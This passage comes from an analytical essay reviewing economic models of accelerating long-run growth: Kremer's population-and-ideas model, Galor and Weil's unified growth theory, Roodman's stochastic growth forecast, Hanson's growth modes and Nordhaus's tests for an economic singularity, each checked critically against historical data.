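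Because ideas are nonrival, the population that matters in the model is everyone whose ideas can reach a place, even after a long delay. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but was far richer, and Kremer doesn't count this against the model, because Belgians could use inventions from all over the world. A test of the model therefore can't compare modern countries. It has to use the world as a whole, or regions that no outside idea could reach.

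### Growth rates over a million years

Kremer used estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990 to calculate the average growth rate in each of the 37 intervals between them. He then fitted a straight line relating that rate to the population at the start of the interval. In Kremer's model, the line should slope upwards and pass through the origin. If technology instead advances at a steady pace regardless of population, the line should be flat and lie above zero.

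In Kremer's fitted line, each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual population growth, with a standard error of 0.03, and the intercept was indistinguishable from zero. Population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. When Kremer gave longer intervals more weight, the slope was 0.50 and the share of variation explained fell to 62 per cent. Three other sets of population estimates gave slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

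This result is less impressive than it looks, because von Foerster's equation already implied a slope of about 0.53. Kremer gave a reason for that curve and refitted it with more data. Many other histories would also produce an upward slope. For example, the slope would be upward if population had stood still until 1700 and then grown by a steady 2 per cent a year, even though the growth rate would have changed only once. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concludes that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

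Kremer anticipated part of this objection. He calculated that population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. On these figures, growth was speeding up long before there were factories. But the figures depend on ancient population estimates, which Garfinkel considers extremely unreliable.

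Kremer also considered a rival model in which technology accelerates regardless of population. To match the population record, the growth rate of technology would have to rise with the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but nothing close to that happened. The model could be right only if the relationship had changed recently, which Kremer finds implausible but the world totals can't rule out.

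### Regions that the rising sea separated

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the oceans and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. The Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and small, nearby Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If these regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones would have had more people and more ideas, and by 1500 they should have had better technology and denser populations.

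The regions' technological ranking in 1500 matched their ranking by size. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians were too, but they lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower, stone tools with handles and a method of making fire. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If size had nothing to do with technology, the chance of the four surviving populations falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

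This comparison is a stronger test than the regression because the model could have failed it even if world growth had accelerated exactly as the equation requires. The Americas could have outstripped the Old World, or Tasmanians could have had better tools than mainland Australians. If technology accelerated by itself, there would be no reason to expect large regions to lead. A single jump in growth around 1800 would not explain their lead either, because the comparison ends three centuries earlier.

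Kremer also used the model to calculate regional population densities. He started every region at the world's average density in 10,000 BC, 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose research productivity so that the Old World would reach its actual density by 1500. This left no constants to adjust for the other regions.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's value |
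|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that population density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly change in 11,500 years. It also correctly predicts that the Old World, with only eleven times as much land as Australia, would become well over a hundred times as dense. Its figure for the Americas is too low by a factor of six.

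The research productivity Kremer needed is also far too high. It implies 3.35 percentage points of growth for each billion people, more than six times the slope in his regression. With 407 million people in 1500, the Old World would have been growing by about 1.4 per cent a year and would have reached its singularity around 1573. The world's actual growth rate was about 0.25 per cent. Kremer acknowledges the mismatch with the regression and suggests some causes, including that the world population in 10,000 BC may have been 10 million rather than 4 million. Using that figure and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region raises the model's density for the Americas to about 0.2, still not much more than half the actual density. The comparison therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than it supports the equation's numbers.

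### Few cases, different crops and lost tools

Five regions are a very small sample, and the odds of 1 in 120 overstate how informative the match is. Flinders Island adds little evidence because a group as small as its population can die out through bad luck. Kremer's text puts the island's area at about 680 square kilometres, which means some 21 people at the starting density. For the other four populations, the chance of a random order matching the prediction is 1 in 24. That rises to 1 in 12 if Australia and Tasmania are treated as tied, since their densities don't settle which should rank higher and the order depends on a judgement about their technology. Kremer also knew the outcome before he made the comparison. The physiologist Jared Diamond, whose account of Tasmania he used, had already blamed its poor technology on its small population.

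Size may also matter for reasons other than the number of inventors. A larger landmass is likely to have more plant and animal species that people can domesticate. Diamond later argued that farming began where the most valuable of these species lived, and that early farmers gained a lasting lead in writing, science and state-building. His account and Kremer's both put the Old World ahead of the Americas, so that ranking is not evidence for one over the other.

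Crops can't explain the difference between Tasmania and mainland Australia, however, because neither had agriculture. Poor land can't explain it either, because more than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has a relatively favourable climate. This is the best evidence for Kremer's mechanism in the comparison, but it is a single pair. Kremer adds that Britain fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC, and that immigrants later brought it farming and metalworking, but the crop explanation fits that example equally well.

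The Tasmanian case also reveals a flaw in the equation. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later lost the ability, although they probably invented a crude boat about 4,000 years ago. Kremer's equation does not allow technology to be lost, because its growth rate, g N, is never negative. The simplest repair is to subtract a constant rate of forgetting, d. Technology then advances only if the population is above d/g, and a smaller group loses technology. Kremer recognises that forgetting could produce several steady states and even paths to extinction, but he thinks this matters little for the world as a whole. He is probably right, though his test depends partly on two small islands, where forgetting matters most.

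### Did better technology make people richer?

In both tests, Kremer assumes that technology before the industrial era raised population but not income per person. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this assumption directly by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500.

They needed a measure of technology that population had not caused. They used the number of years since people in each country began farming, because places that farmed earlier had better communications, transport and metalwork thousands of years later. In case something else had caused both early farming and dense population, they also predicted the date of farming from the number of wild species in each region that could be domesticated.

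In the full sample of 147 countries, 1 per cent more years of farming was associated with about 1.1 per cent higher population density in 1500. The estimate based on wild species, for 96 countries, was 2.1 per cent. Incomes are known for far fewer countries. For countries with data on both income and population density, the table gives the effects of 1 per cent more years of farming, after allowing for land quality, geography and continent.

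| Year | Countries | Effect on population density | Effect on income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 1.01% | 0.11% |
| 1000 | 26 | 0.83% | 0.07% |
| 1500 | 31 | 1.34% | 0.16% |

None of the income effects differs significantly from zero. More productive land shows the same pattern. In 1500, land that was 1 per cent more productive went with 0.58 per cent more people per square kilometre and only 0.04 per cent more income. Ashraf and Galor also looked at changes within countries. In countries whose technology had improved more between 1000 BC and the year 1, population density rose more over the next thousand years, but income hardly responded.

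With about 30 countries, finding no effect on income is weak evidence that there was none. The margin of error for 1500 allows an effect of up to about 0.4 per cent. The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison. The test would be circular if he had filled gaps by assuming that everyone lived near subsistence, but he indicated that he had not. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with more frequent income data, the effect for the year 1000 rose to 0.12 per cent and became marginally significant, but remained much smaller than the effect on density. Income may not have been perfectly flat, but most of the gain from better technology seems to have gone into larger populations.

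This supports only the Malthusian half of Kremer's model. Ashraf and Galor note that their predictions hold whether or not population affects technology, so their results would look the same if inventions had arrived at random. The evidence that more people produce more ideas still comes mainly from the separated regions.

### What the model forecasts once incomes rise

A model that holds income at subsistence can't describe the past two centuries. In his fuller version, Kremer lets population respond gradually to income. Population growth speeds up as income rises while people are poor, then slows as they become richer. He based this pattern on economists' studies of why richer parents have fewer children. The reasons include the higher value of their time and the greater cost of education.

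This limit on population growth eventually ends its acceleration. As population rises, technology improves faster, so population has to grow faster to keep income per person down. Eventually it would need to grow faster than its maximum rate. Income then rises past the level at which families start to become smaller, and population growth slows. Growth in income per person speeds up at the same time, because technology is still accelerating and fewer new people share the gains. This slowdown in population growth prevents the population singularity, even without famine or environmental collapse.

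What comes next depends on how many children rich people have and on whether ideas get harder to find:

- If deaths outnumber births in rich societies, population eventually dwindles towards zero.
- If population levels off and each idea still adds the same percentage, technology grows at a constant rate.
- If population keeps growing and each idea still adds the same percentage, the growth rate of income rises without limit.
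- If ideas get harder to find and population grows steadily, income settles into steady growth at a rate proportional to population growth.

Kremer doesn't choose between these outcomes or put dates on them. The model does imply that population growth will fall as incomes rise, and population growth has continued to fall since 1993. This only weakly supports the model, because population growth had already been falling for more than twenty years when he wrote, and he chose the relationship between income and births to match what economists had observed.

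### A slow change that ends in a bifurcation

Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, derived the fall in births from parents' decisions instead of assuming it. They start from an observation by the economist Theodore Schultz. When farming methods stay the same for generations, children learn all they need by watching their parents, and school is of little use. When methods change quickly, inherited know-how goes out of date, and education becomes useful because it helps people judge what is new. Parents therefore respond to faster technological change by having fewer children and educating each one more.

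In the model, parents provide no schooling until technological progress passes a threshold. Progress in turn speeds up with the education of the workforce and with the size of the population. What happens depends on how large the population is:

- A small population has one steady state, with slow progress, no schooling and income near subsistence.
- A medium-sized population has three. Two are stable, the poor one and another with schooling and rapid progress, and an unstable one lies between them.
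- A large population has only the state with schooling and rapid progress.

Population grows very slowly in the poor state, so it acts like a slowly increasing parameter. An economy that starts poor stays poor even after the better state becomes possible, until population reaches a critical size at which progress is fast enough to make schooling worthwhile even for families that have never had any. The poor state then disappears in a bifurcation. Education speeds up progress, which raises the value of education, until the economy settles into modern growth.

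During the long poor period, the signs of a coming change were the slow rise in population and the slightly faster progress that came with it. Someone who recorded only incomes and schooling would have missed them, like the ecologist with records of a steady insect population.

At first, the take-off makes population grow faster, because better-off parents can afford more children. Later, the demand for schooling outweighs this effect and births fall. The English record broadly fits this sequence. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Births per 1,000 women of childbearing age fell from 154 a year in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. As separate evidence for the link between technological change and schooling, Galor and Weil cite a study of India's green revolution, in which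 new farming technology raised the return to education and school enrolment followed.

Galor (2005), in *Unified Growth Theory*, surveys the models that grew out of this approach, which aim to cover stagnation, take-off and modern growth with a single set of equations. This addresses Kremer's complaint that models with sharp breaks do little to predict when an economy will switch from one state to another. In Galor and Weil's model, the economy switches when population reaches a critical size, but they give no figure for that size and make no firm prediction about population growth after the take-off.

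*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) uses a related model of population and ideas. According to Roodman, it went furthest in fitting such a model to historical data, with a series that begins in 25,000 BC. Even so, a forecaster in 1700 could not have used Galor and Weil's model to predict when growth would take off, because she would have needed to know how fast technology must change before schooling becomes worthwhile. A society that had never reached that speed would have had no records from which to estimate it.

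## Roodman's model of world output since 10,000 BCE

Falling birth rates ended the acceleration of world population, but total output kept growing because people became richer. Roodman therefore applied the growth equation to gross world product, which he considers a better indicator of humanity's capacity to innovate than population is. He did this work in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, and posted the technical paper as a preprint in May 2026.

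Roodman's preferred series has 36 figures for world output, in 1990 dollars. It begins in 10,000 BCE, with 4 million people producing $400 each, or $1.6 billion a year, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion.

### Adding chance to the growth equation

Most earlier researchers fitted a smooth curve to such data and treated the gaps between curve and data as errors. But history contains real shocks, and under a feedback law their effects build up. If a plague shrinks the economy in 1350, the smaller economy also grows more slowly in 1360 and falls further behind the path it would have taken. Kremer's regression leaves this out because it adds one separate random error to the growth rate of each interval. Roodman wanted a model in which shocks feed into later growth over intervals of any length, since the gaps between his figures range from 5,000 years at the start of the series to nine years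 at the end.

He used a stochastic differential equation, which adds a random draw to every small change in a quantity. Roodman's equation for output Y is

dY = (s Y^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ Y^(1+B/2) dW.

The first term is the growth equation. The term δY allows for a steady gain or loss, such as the forgetting of old knowledge. In the last term, dW is a random draw that averages zero, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Positive and negative draws partly cancel, so the sum of a century's draws is typically only ten times as large as one year's.

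A computer can simulate this equation in small steps, drawing a new random number at each step. Every run produces a different history from the same starting point. In one of Roodman's runs the economy takes off by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't taken off by 5000 CE. Thousands of runs give a probability distribution for output at any date.

Roodman chose the power of Y in the shock term because it gives an exact formula for that distribution. He could then search for the constants that make the historical figures most probable. In tests on simulated histories with a known B, his estimates of B were typically off by 0.05, compared with 0.14 for Kremer's method. But the formula requires shocks to get larger as growth gets faster, whether or not real shocks did.

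### An infinite economy in 2047

Roodman estimates the feedback exponent B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In simulations starting from 2019 output, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The fitted model gives a probability of about 10^−69 that this explosion never happens, although Roodman had hoped that including random shocks would make it possible but avoidable.

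Roodman also ran the model 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE. The historical series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of those runs. This is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds, because Roodman had fitted the model's constants to that series. The series is also a single history, so if output is near the middle of the runs in 1000 CE, it is likely to be near the middle in 1100 too, and the later observation adds little information.

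The results depend on which data he includes:

| Data | B | Median explosion date | Probability of no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 5 × 10^−139 |
| From 1 million BCE, every tenth year after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 × 10^−44 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 4 × 10^−154 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every tenth year after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 × 10^−70 |

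Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are even more speculative, and because ideas could not spread freely before people had language. He uses every tenth year after 1950 because yearly figures include short slumps and recoveries, which can hide a long-run tendency to accelerate. These reasons are sensible, but the choice between yearly and ten-yearly data by itself moves the predicted date by 26 years.

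The predicted explosion date also depends on the year the data series ends. When Roodman ended it in 2000, the median date was 2031. Extending it to 2019 moved the median to 2047.

### Where the model missed

Roodman scored each output figure by its percentile in the distribution the model predicts from the previous figure. With the model's constants fitted to the whole series, the percentiles passed a test for even spread, though with so few figures the test could easily miss a fault. They failed a test for independence, because high percentiles tended to follow high ones and low percentiles low ones.

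In Roodman's hindcast, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths simulated from 1700, and the values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. If the model were right, there would be only about a 1 in 100 chance of three consecutive values above the 90th percentile anywhere among the fourteen that Roodman scored. The four values since 1990 were all low. The industrial revolution was thus more sudden than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower.

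The dates at which output doubled show this without any simulation. The table interpolates between the figures in Roodman's series.

| Output (billions of 1990 dollars) | Reached around | Years since previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 166 | 1110 | |
| 332 | 1580 | 470 |
| 665 | 1800 | 220 |
| 1,330 | 1878 | 78 |
| 2,660 | 1911 | 33 |
| 5,320 | 1950 | 39 |
| 10,600 | 1965 | 15 |
| 21,300 | 1983 | 18 |
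| 42,500 | 2004 | 21 |

With B at 0.55 and no shocks, each doubling of world output should take 0.68 times as long as the one before. Doubling times shrank much faster than that between 1580 and 1911, and they have grown longer since 1965.

Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so by the same ratio the next doubling should take 13 years, which requires growth of about 5.5 per cent a year. The one after that should take 9 years, then 6, and the whole series, starting in 2019, adds up to 41 years and ends near 2060. On this path, the world economy would be about 41 per cent larger in 2026 than in 2019. It has grown by roughly 3 per cent a year, including the pandemic slump of 2020, so it is only about 23 per cent larger.

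Roodman's fitted model predicts even faster growth, so its median date is earlier than 2060. With his preferred constants, median growth from 2019 to 2026 is about 7.5 per cent a year. Growth of 3 per cent a year is near the 16th percentile of simulated paths, which is only mild evidence against the model. Growth would have to stay at 3 per cent until about 2035 to fall to the 5th percentile.

The model passes this test easily because its shocks are far too large. Its constants imply that in 2019 a typical one-year shock would raise or lower growth by about 10 percentage points. In Roodman's data, annual growth has stayed between −1 and 7.5 per cent since 1950. He warned that tying the shocks to the growth rate might make them the wrong size. With shocks as small as those of recent decades, a model that predicted 7.5 per cent growth would have ruled out seven years of 3 per cent growth.

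### How Roodman reads the infinity

Roodman's model describes the past fairly well but leads to infinite output, which he does not believe will happen. Part of his explanation is that standard economic theory leads to the same result once it treats technology as something people invest in. He illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. After a generation of investment, there are two units of each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output quadruples to 4. Investment is now four times as large, so in the next generation each input rises from 2 to 6 and output grows ninefold, to 36.

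Robert Solow's standard growth model produces steady growth only because it assumes that technology improves at a constant rate, whatever the economy spends on it. Roodman shows that if output helps to produce every input, steady positive growth is possible only for special values of the model's constants. This weakens the common objection that accelerating growth is strange and steady growth normal. But it doesn't show which will happen, and growth in rich countries has been fairly steady for two centuries.

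Roodman thinks at least three things the model omits must matter before the predicted date. New ideas take time to spread, while the equation applies them everywhere at once. People change how much they invest when circumstances change. The economy also needs energy and natural resources. To a simulation with several inputs, he added natural resources that renewed slowly as production used them up. The economy still took off, but it exhausted its resources and output collapsed to zero.

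Roodman concludes that the long-run economy is unstable and could surge or collapse, and he considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause of a surge. This conclusion is reasonable, but it is much harder to test than his equation because it gives no date and allows for either outcome.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The industrial revolution came more suddenly than Roodman's smooth law predicts, but an older model is built around sudden changes. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), divides two million years of world output into a few periods of exponential growth. If a large farming economy doubles every 900 years and a tiny industrial economy within it doubles every 15, total output grows at the farming rate until the industrial part becomes large, and then at the industrial rate. The overall growth rate jumps even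 though each part grows at a constant rate.

Hanson fitted two versions. One adds the growth modes together. The other, which he prefers, lets an old and a new mode complement or displace each other, so the change between them can be gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
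| Intermediate | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both versions had an average error of less than 2 per cent. The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10 per cent and a singularity in 2004. This comparison somewhat favours the modes, since each version has eight adjustable constants, compared with three for a hyperbola.

Hanson also tested his models by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth by 2000. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and the preferred version predicted 22-fold. In his data, it grew 37-fold. The first result is impressive, but part of the 37-fold rise was an assumption. The figures came from the economist Brad De Long, who, according to Roodman, had multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for better and more varied goods.

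Growth since then is a fairer test. In Hanson's preferred version, the world was halfway through the transition from farming to industry in 2020, which implies growth of 5 to 6 per cent a year. Actual growth from 2000 to 2019 was 3.7 per cent, or about 4.4 per cent with an adjustment like De Long's. The simple sum implies about 4.7 per cent, which is closer. So Hanson's preferred version, like Roodman's model, predicted an acceleration that hasn't happened.

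Hanson assumed that the jump in speed to the next growth mode would resemble earlier ones. Farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. His third example was the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by these ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

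Hanson expected the change within a century, but his method barely constrains the date. If each mode lasts for a similar amount of growth, the possible dates for the preferred version run from 1976 to 2120, depending on which earlier mode he uses as a guide and how he measures its growth. The predicted speed also varied between versions of the work. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) put the new doubling time between one month and four years.

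Roodman's and Hanson's models differ most clearly in how early an explosion in growth would be visible. In Roodman's model, growth is hyperbolic and should speed up visibly for decades beforehand. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode has almost no effect on growth in 2040, raises the growth rate slightly in 2041, and by 2047 has multiplied output by a larger factor than the previous two million years did. Steady growth today is therefore evidence against Roodman's forecast but almost no evidence about whether a new mode is coming.

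### How much of the ancient record is guesswork

Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the ancient population figures are mostly guesses, and that a few separate revolutions fit them at least as well as one long acceleration. Both objections also apply to output. He fitted the growth equation to population figures from before 1700 and found a feedback exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes exponential growth, and its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate.

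Roodman's series has 36 figures, 21 of them for dates before 1500. Of those 21, only the figures for the years 1 and 1000 use separate estimates of income. For 10,000 BCE, he assumed that income was at bare subsistence. For the other early dates, he multiplied population by an income per person that he assumed rose and fell with population. As a result, income per person falls slightly between 1300 and 1400 in his series, although historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death.

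The population figures come mainly from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, partly because authors copy one another. A database for climate researchers lists possible errors of 25 per cent for 1700, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people for around 750,000 BCE, but Roodman noticed that the area and population density used to calculate it multiply to nearly 10 million.

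Errors of this size can create or remove an acceleration. In Roodman's series, population grew by 0.037 per cent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 and by 0.064 per cent a year from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was 50 per cent higher than he assumes, which is well within the database's range of error, these rates become 0.041 and 0.037 per cent, and growth would have slowed slightly over the farming era.

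Roodman tested his results by raising or lowering every figure by its possible error. This moved the median explosion date by only three or four years. Because the test shifts all the ancient figures in the same direction, it can't show what happens if the figure for the year 1 is too low and the one for 1500 is right, which is the kind of error that matters for Garfinkel's argument.

Roodman's other defence is that the model is simple. It describes twelve thousand years with four constants, so anyone who adds a break around 1800 should show that it is needed. His own percentiles are some evidence that it is, because they include three extreme values in a row, as a break would produce. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a reply to Garfinkel, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the whole record, but the data for the centuries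 between the spread of farming and 1500 can hardly support any conclusion about acceleration.

Recent work on productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, suggests that growth accelerates in separate steps. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Constant yearly additions correspond to B = −1 in the growth equation, so the percentage growth rate falls between these increases. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found the same pattern across countries and periods. Total output also grows with population and capital, so these results do not directly refute Roodman's equation, but they count against the idea that technology, which drives the feedback, accelerates continuously.

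Even if Garfinkel is right about the past, growth could still explode. Roodman points out that Hanson's growth modes would also lead to a singularity if they kept arriving, each faster than the last. A single law predicts continued acceleration, but if past growth came from separate revolutions, there are only two examples from which to guess whether a third will occur.

### Why 10^−69 says so little

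Roodman's model puts the probability that the world economy avoids an explosion at 10^−69, but that figure holds only if the equation is exactly right. In the model, an economy can avoid an explosion only if bad luck shrinks it until losses outweigh new investment. With Roodman's preferred constants, that happens below an output of about $69 million a year, roughly what 170,000 people would produce at subsistence. Output in 2019 was a million times larger, so 10^−69 is the chance of a near-total collapse. It does not include the chance that growth levels off because birth rates fall, resources run short or useful ideas run out, since the model leaves out all three.

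Roodman's statistical test decisively rejects a single exponential law for all twelve thousand years, but hardly anyone defends such a law. He did not run the same test against Hanson's growth modes or a one-off change around 1800.

The method's certainty can be misleading, as its results for other quantities show. For world population, it gives a probability of about 7 × 10^−83 that population never becomes infinite, and a median explosion date of 2175. Yet population growth has been slowing for half a century, and the UN expects a peak in the 2080s. For income per person, the median explosion date is 2028, nineteen years before the date for total output, even though infinite income per person would make total output infinite too. Roodman says the model suits these quantities less well than output, but readers could not tell this from the tiny probabilities alone.

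Roodman states that his simulations include the randomness of history and the uncertainty in his constants, but not uncertainty about the structure of the model. That last uncertainty dominates any realistic forecast. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the model is right, and thinks that if it is wrong there is an even chance of no explosion. Her overall probability of no explosion is then

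0.99 × 10^−69 + 0.01 × 0.5,

or about 0.5 per cent. The first term contributes nothing that anyone could notice, and replacing it with 10^−20 or 10^−150 would not change the answer. Almost all of her doubt comes from the 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. Given how the model has done since 1960, 99 per cent confidence in it would be far too high.

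## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching economic singularity

Roodman's model tracks total output alone, so it can detect an acceleration only after output has begun to accelerate. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, asked what else must change if information technology is driving growth towards a singularity, and then looked for those changes in American statistics. He circulated a first version in 2015, and the journal version, Nordhaus (2021), reached the same conclusion.

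Nordhaus started by asking why growth in the wider economy didn't speed up between 1940 and 2014, even though the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year. He argues that people can't eat electronic output, and that producing anything also takes labour, energy and materials. Progress in computing therefore raises growth only in proportion to computing's share of costs. If an input accounts for 1 per cent of costs, doubling it every year adds only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Growth speeds up if that share rises to 10 per cent and then 50, and whether it rises depends on the elasticity of substitution.

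### The elasticity of substitution

This elasticity, written σ, measures how readily buyers replace one thing with another when relative prices change. If machines become 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, firms increase the number of machines per worker by σ per cent. Suppose the relative price of machines halves:

- If σ is 2, firms use four times as many machines per worker, so spending on machines doubles relative to wages.
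- If σ is 1, firms use twice as many, and the split between machines and wages stays the same.
- If σ is 0.5, firms use only 1.4 times as many, so spending on machines falls by about 30 per cent relative to wages.

So as machines get cheaper, their share of income grows only if σ is above 1.

The same number determines how much the extra machines can produce. Economists often write output Y from capital K and labour L as

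Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

which becomes Y = √(KL) when σ is 1. The table keeps one worker and adds machines. The percentages are capital's share of income.

| Machines | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| 10 | 1.8 (9%) | 3.2 (50%) | 4.3 (76%) |
| 100 | 1.98 (1%) | 10 (50%) | 30 (91%) |
| 1,000 | 1.998 (0.1%) | 32 (50%) | 266 (97%) |

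When σ is 0.5, output can never reach 2, however many machines there are, because the single worker is a bottleneck. This is the argument that the slowest sector limits growth. Once machines are abundant enough, having more of them or getting better at making them adds almost nothing to output. When σ is 2, the worker matters less and less as machines accumulate, and output grows almost in proportion to the number of machines.

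### Two routes to faster growth

On the first route, consumers substitute one good for another. Suppose the economy makes information, whose productivity rises by 10 per cent a year, and handicrafts, whose productivity never changes. If σ is above 1, people spend a growing share of their money on information as it gets cheaper, and growth in consumption rises towards 10 per cent. If σ is below 1, they spend a growing share on handicrafts, and growth falls towards zero. The economist William Baumol described this second outcome, known as the cost disease. Even with σ above 1, this route can't produce a singularity, because growth in consumption never exceeds productivity growth in the fastest sector.

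On the second route, producers replace labour with information capital, meaning computers, software and the like. The growth rate of output is then

α × (h + growth rate of K) + (1 − α) × (growth rate of L),

where h is the yearly improvement in the quality of capital and α is capital's weight in production. In competitive markets, α equals capital's share of income. If σ is above 1, α rises towards 1 and labour drops out of the equation. Unlike labour, capital is something the economy can produce, so more output pays for more capital, which produces more output. Once α is practically 1, the growth rate becomes

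h + s × Y/K,

where s is the share of output that people invest. The ratio Y/K itself grows at the rate h. If h is 10 per cent a year, the second term doubles every seven years, so growth of 20 per cent becomes 30 per cent after seven years, 50 per cent after fourteen and 90 per cent after twenty-one.

Nordhaus simulated this with σ at 1.25 and a constant labour force. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were rising by 200 per cent a year, although workers' share of income was falling towards zero. In *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson points out that growth accelerates in this simulation even though the rate of innovation is constant.

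This growth is roughly doubly exponential, which is not strictly a finite-time singularity. In a related model, *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) lets capital become more productive as the economy accumulates data, and this feedback makes output infinite at a finite date. Nordhaus leaves out the feedback and assumes that capital improves at a fixed rate. For practical purposes, he dates the singularity to when growth passes 20 per cent a year.

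An elasticity above 1 is enough in his model only because capital keeps improving. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that if growth comes only from accumulating capital, the threshold may be higher than 1, depending on the model's other constants.

### Six tests and a date around 2100

To test the demand route, Nordhaus compared price changes with changes in spending across 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. The results slightly favored Baumol's view. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six information categories, such as internet services and telephones, gained share in every period, but he found no consistent sign that falling prices were the reason.

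He then ran six tests of the supply route.

| Indicator | Prediction | American data | Result | Time until 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Earlier studies and recent statistics | Ambiguous, close to 1 | – |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Output per unit of all inputs, 1890–2014 | Negative, peaked in the 1950s | – |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | All income except pay, 1948–2015 | Positive | About 100 years |
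| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Quality-adjusted private capital since 1960 | Negative, falling slowly | – |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Value of private fixed assets, 1960–2012 | Positive | Over 100 years |
| Unmeasured productivity gains from IT | Visible in industries that use IT | Productivity outside the IT industries | Negative | – |

The last test addresses a complaint from Silicon Valley that official statistics miss much of what digital technology produces. If statisticians had underestimated improvements in computers, the gains should have appeared as unexplained productivity growth in the industries that use computers. Nordhaus found no broad rise in such growth. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also credits him with tests of capital prices and wages. Capital other than computers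 was getting cheaper only slowly, and wage growth was slowing.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". He estimated dates by extending trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. If the share kept rising at its recent pace of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years.

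The dates are the weakest part of the work, as Nordhaus half admits when he calls such projections primitive. He extrapolates in a straight line, although in his model the change should accelerate. The 80 per cent threshold also depends on his choice of 10 per cent for h. With faster improvement, growth could take off while labour still earned a large part of income. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which American output grows by 15 per cent a year in 2030 and labour still receives 45 per cent of income.

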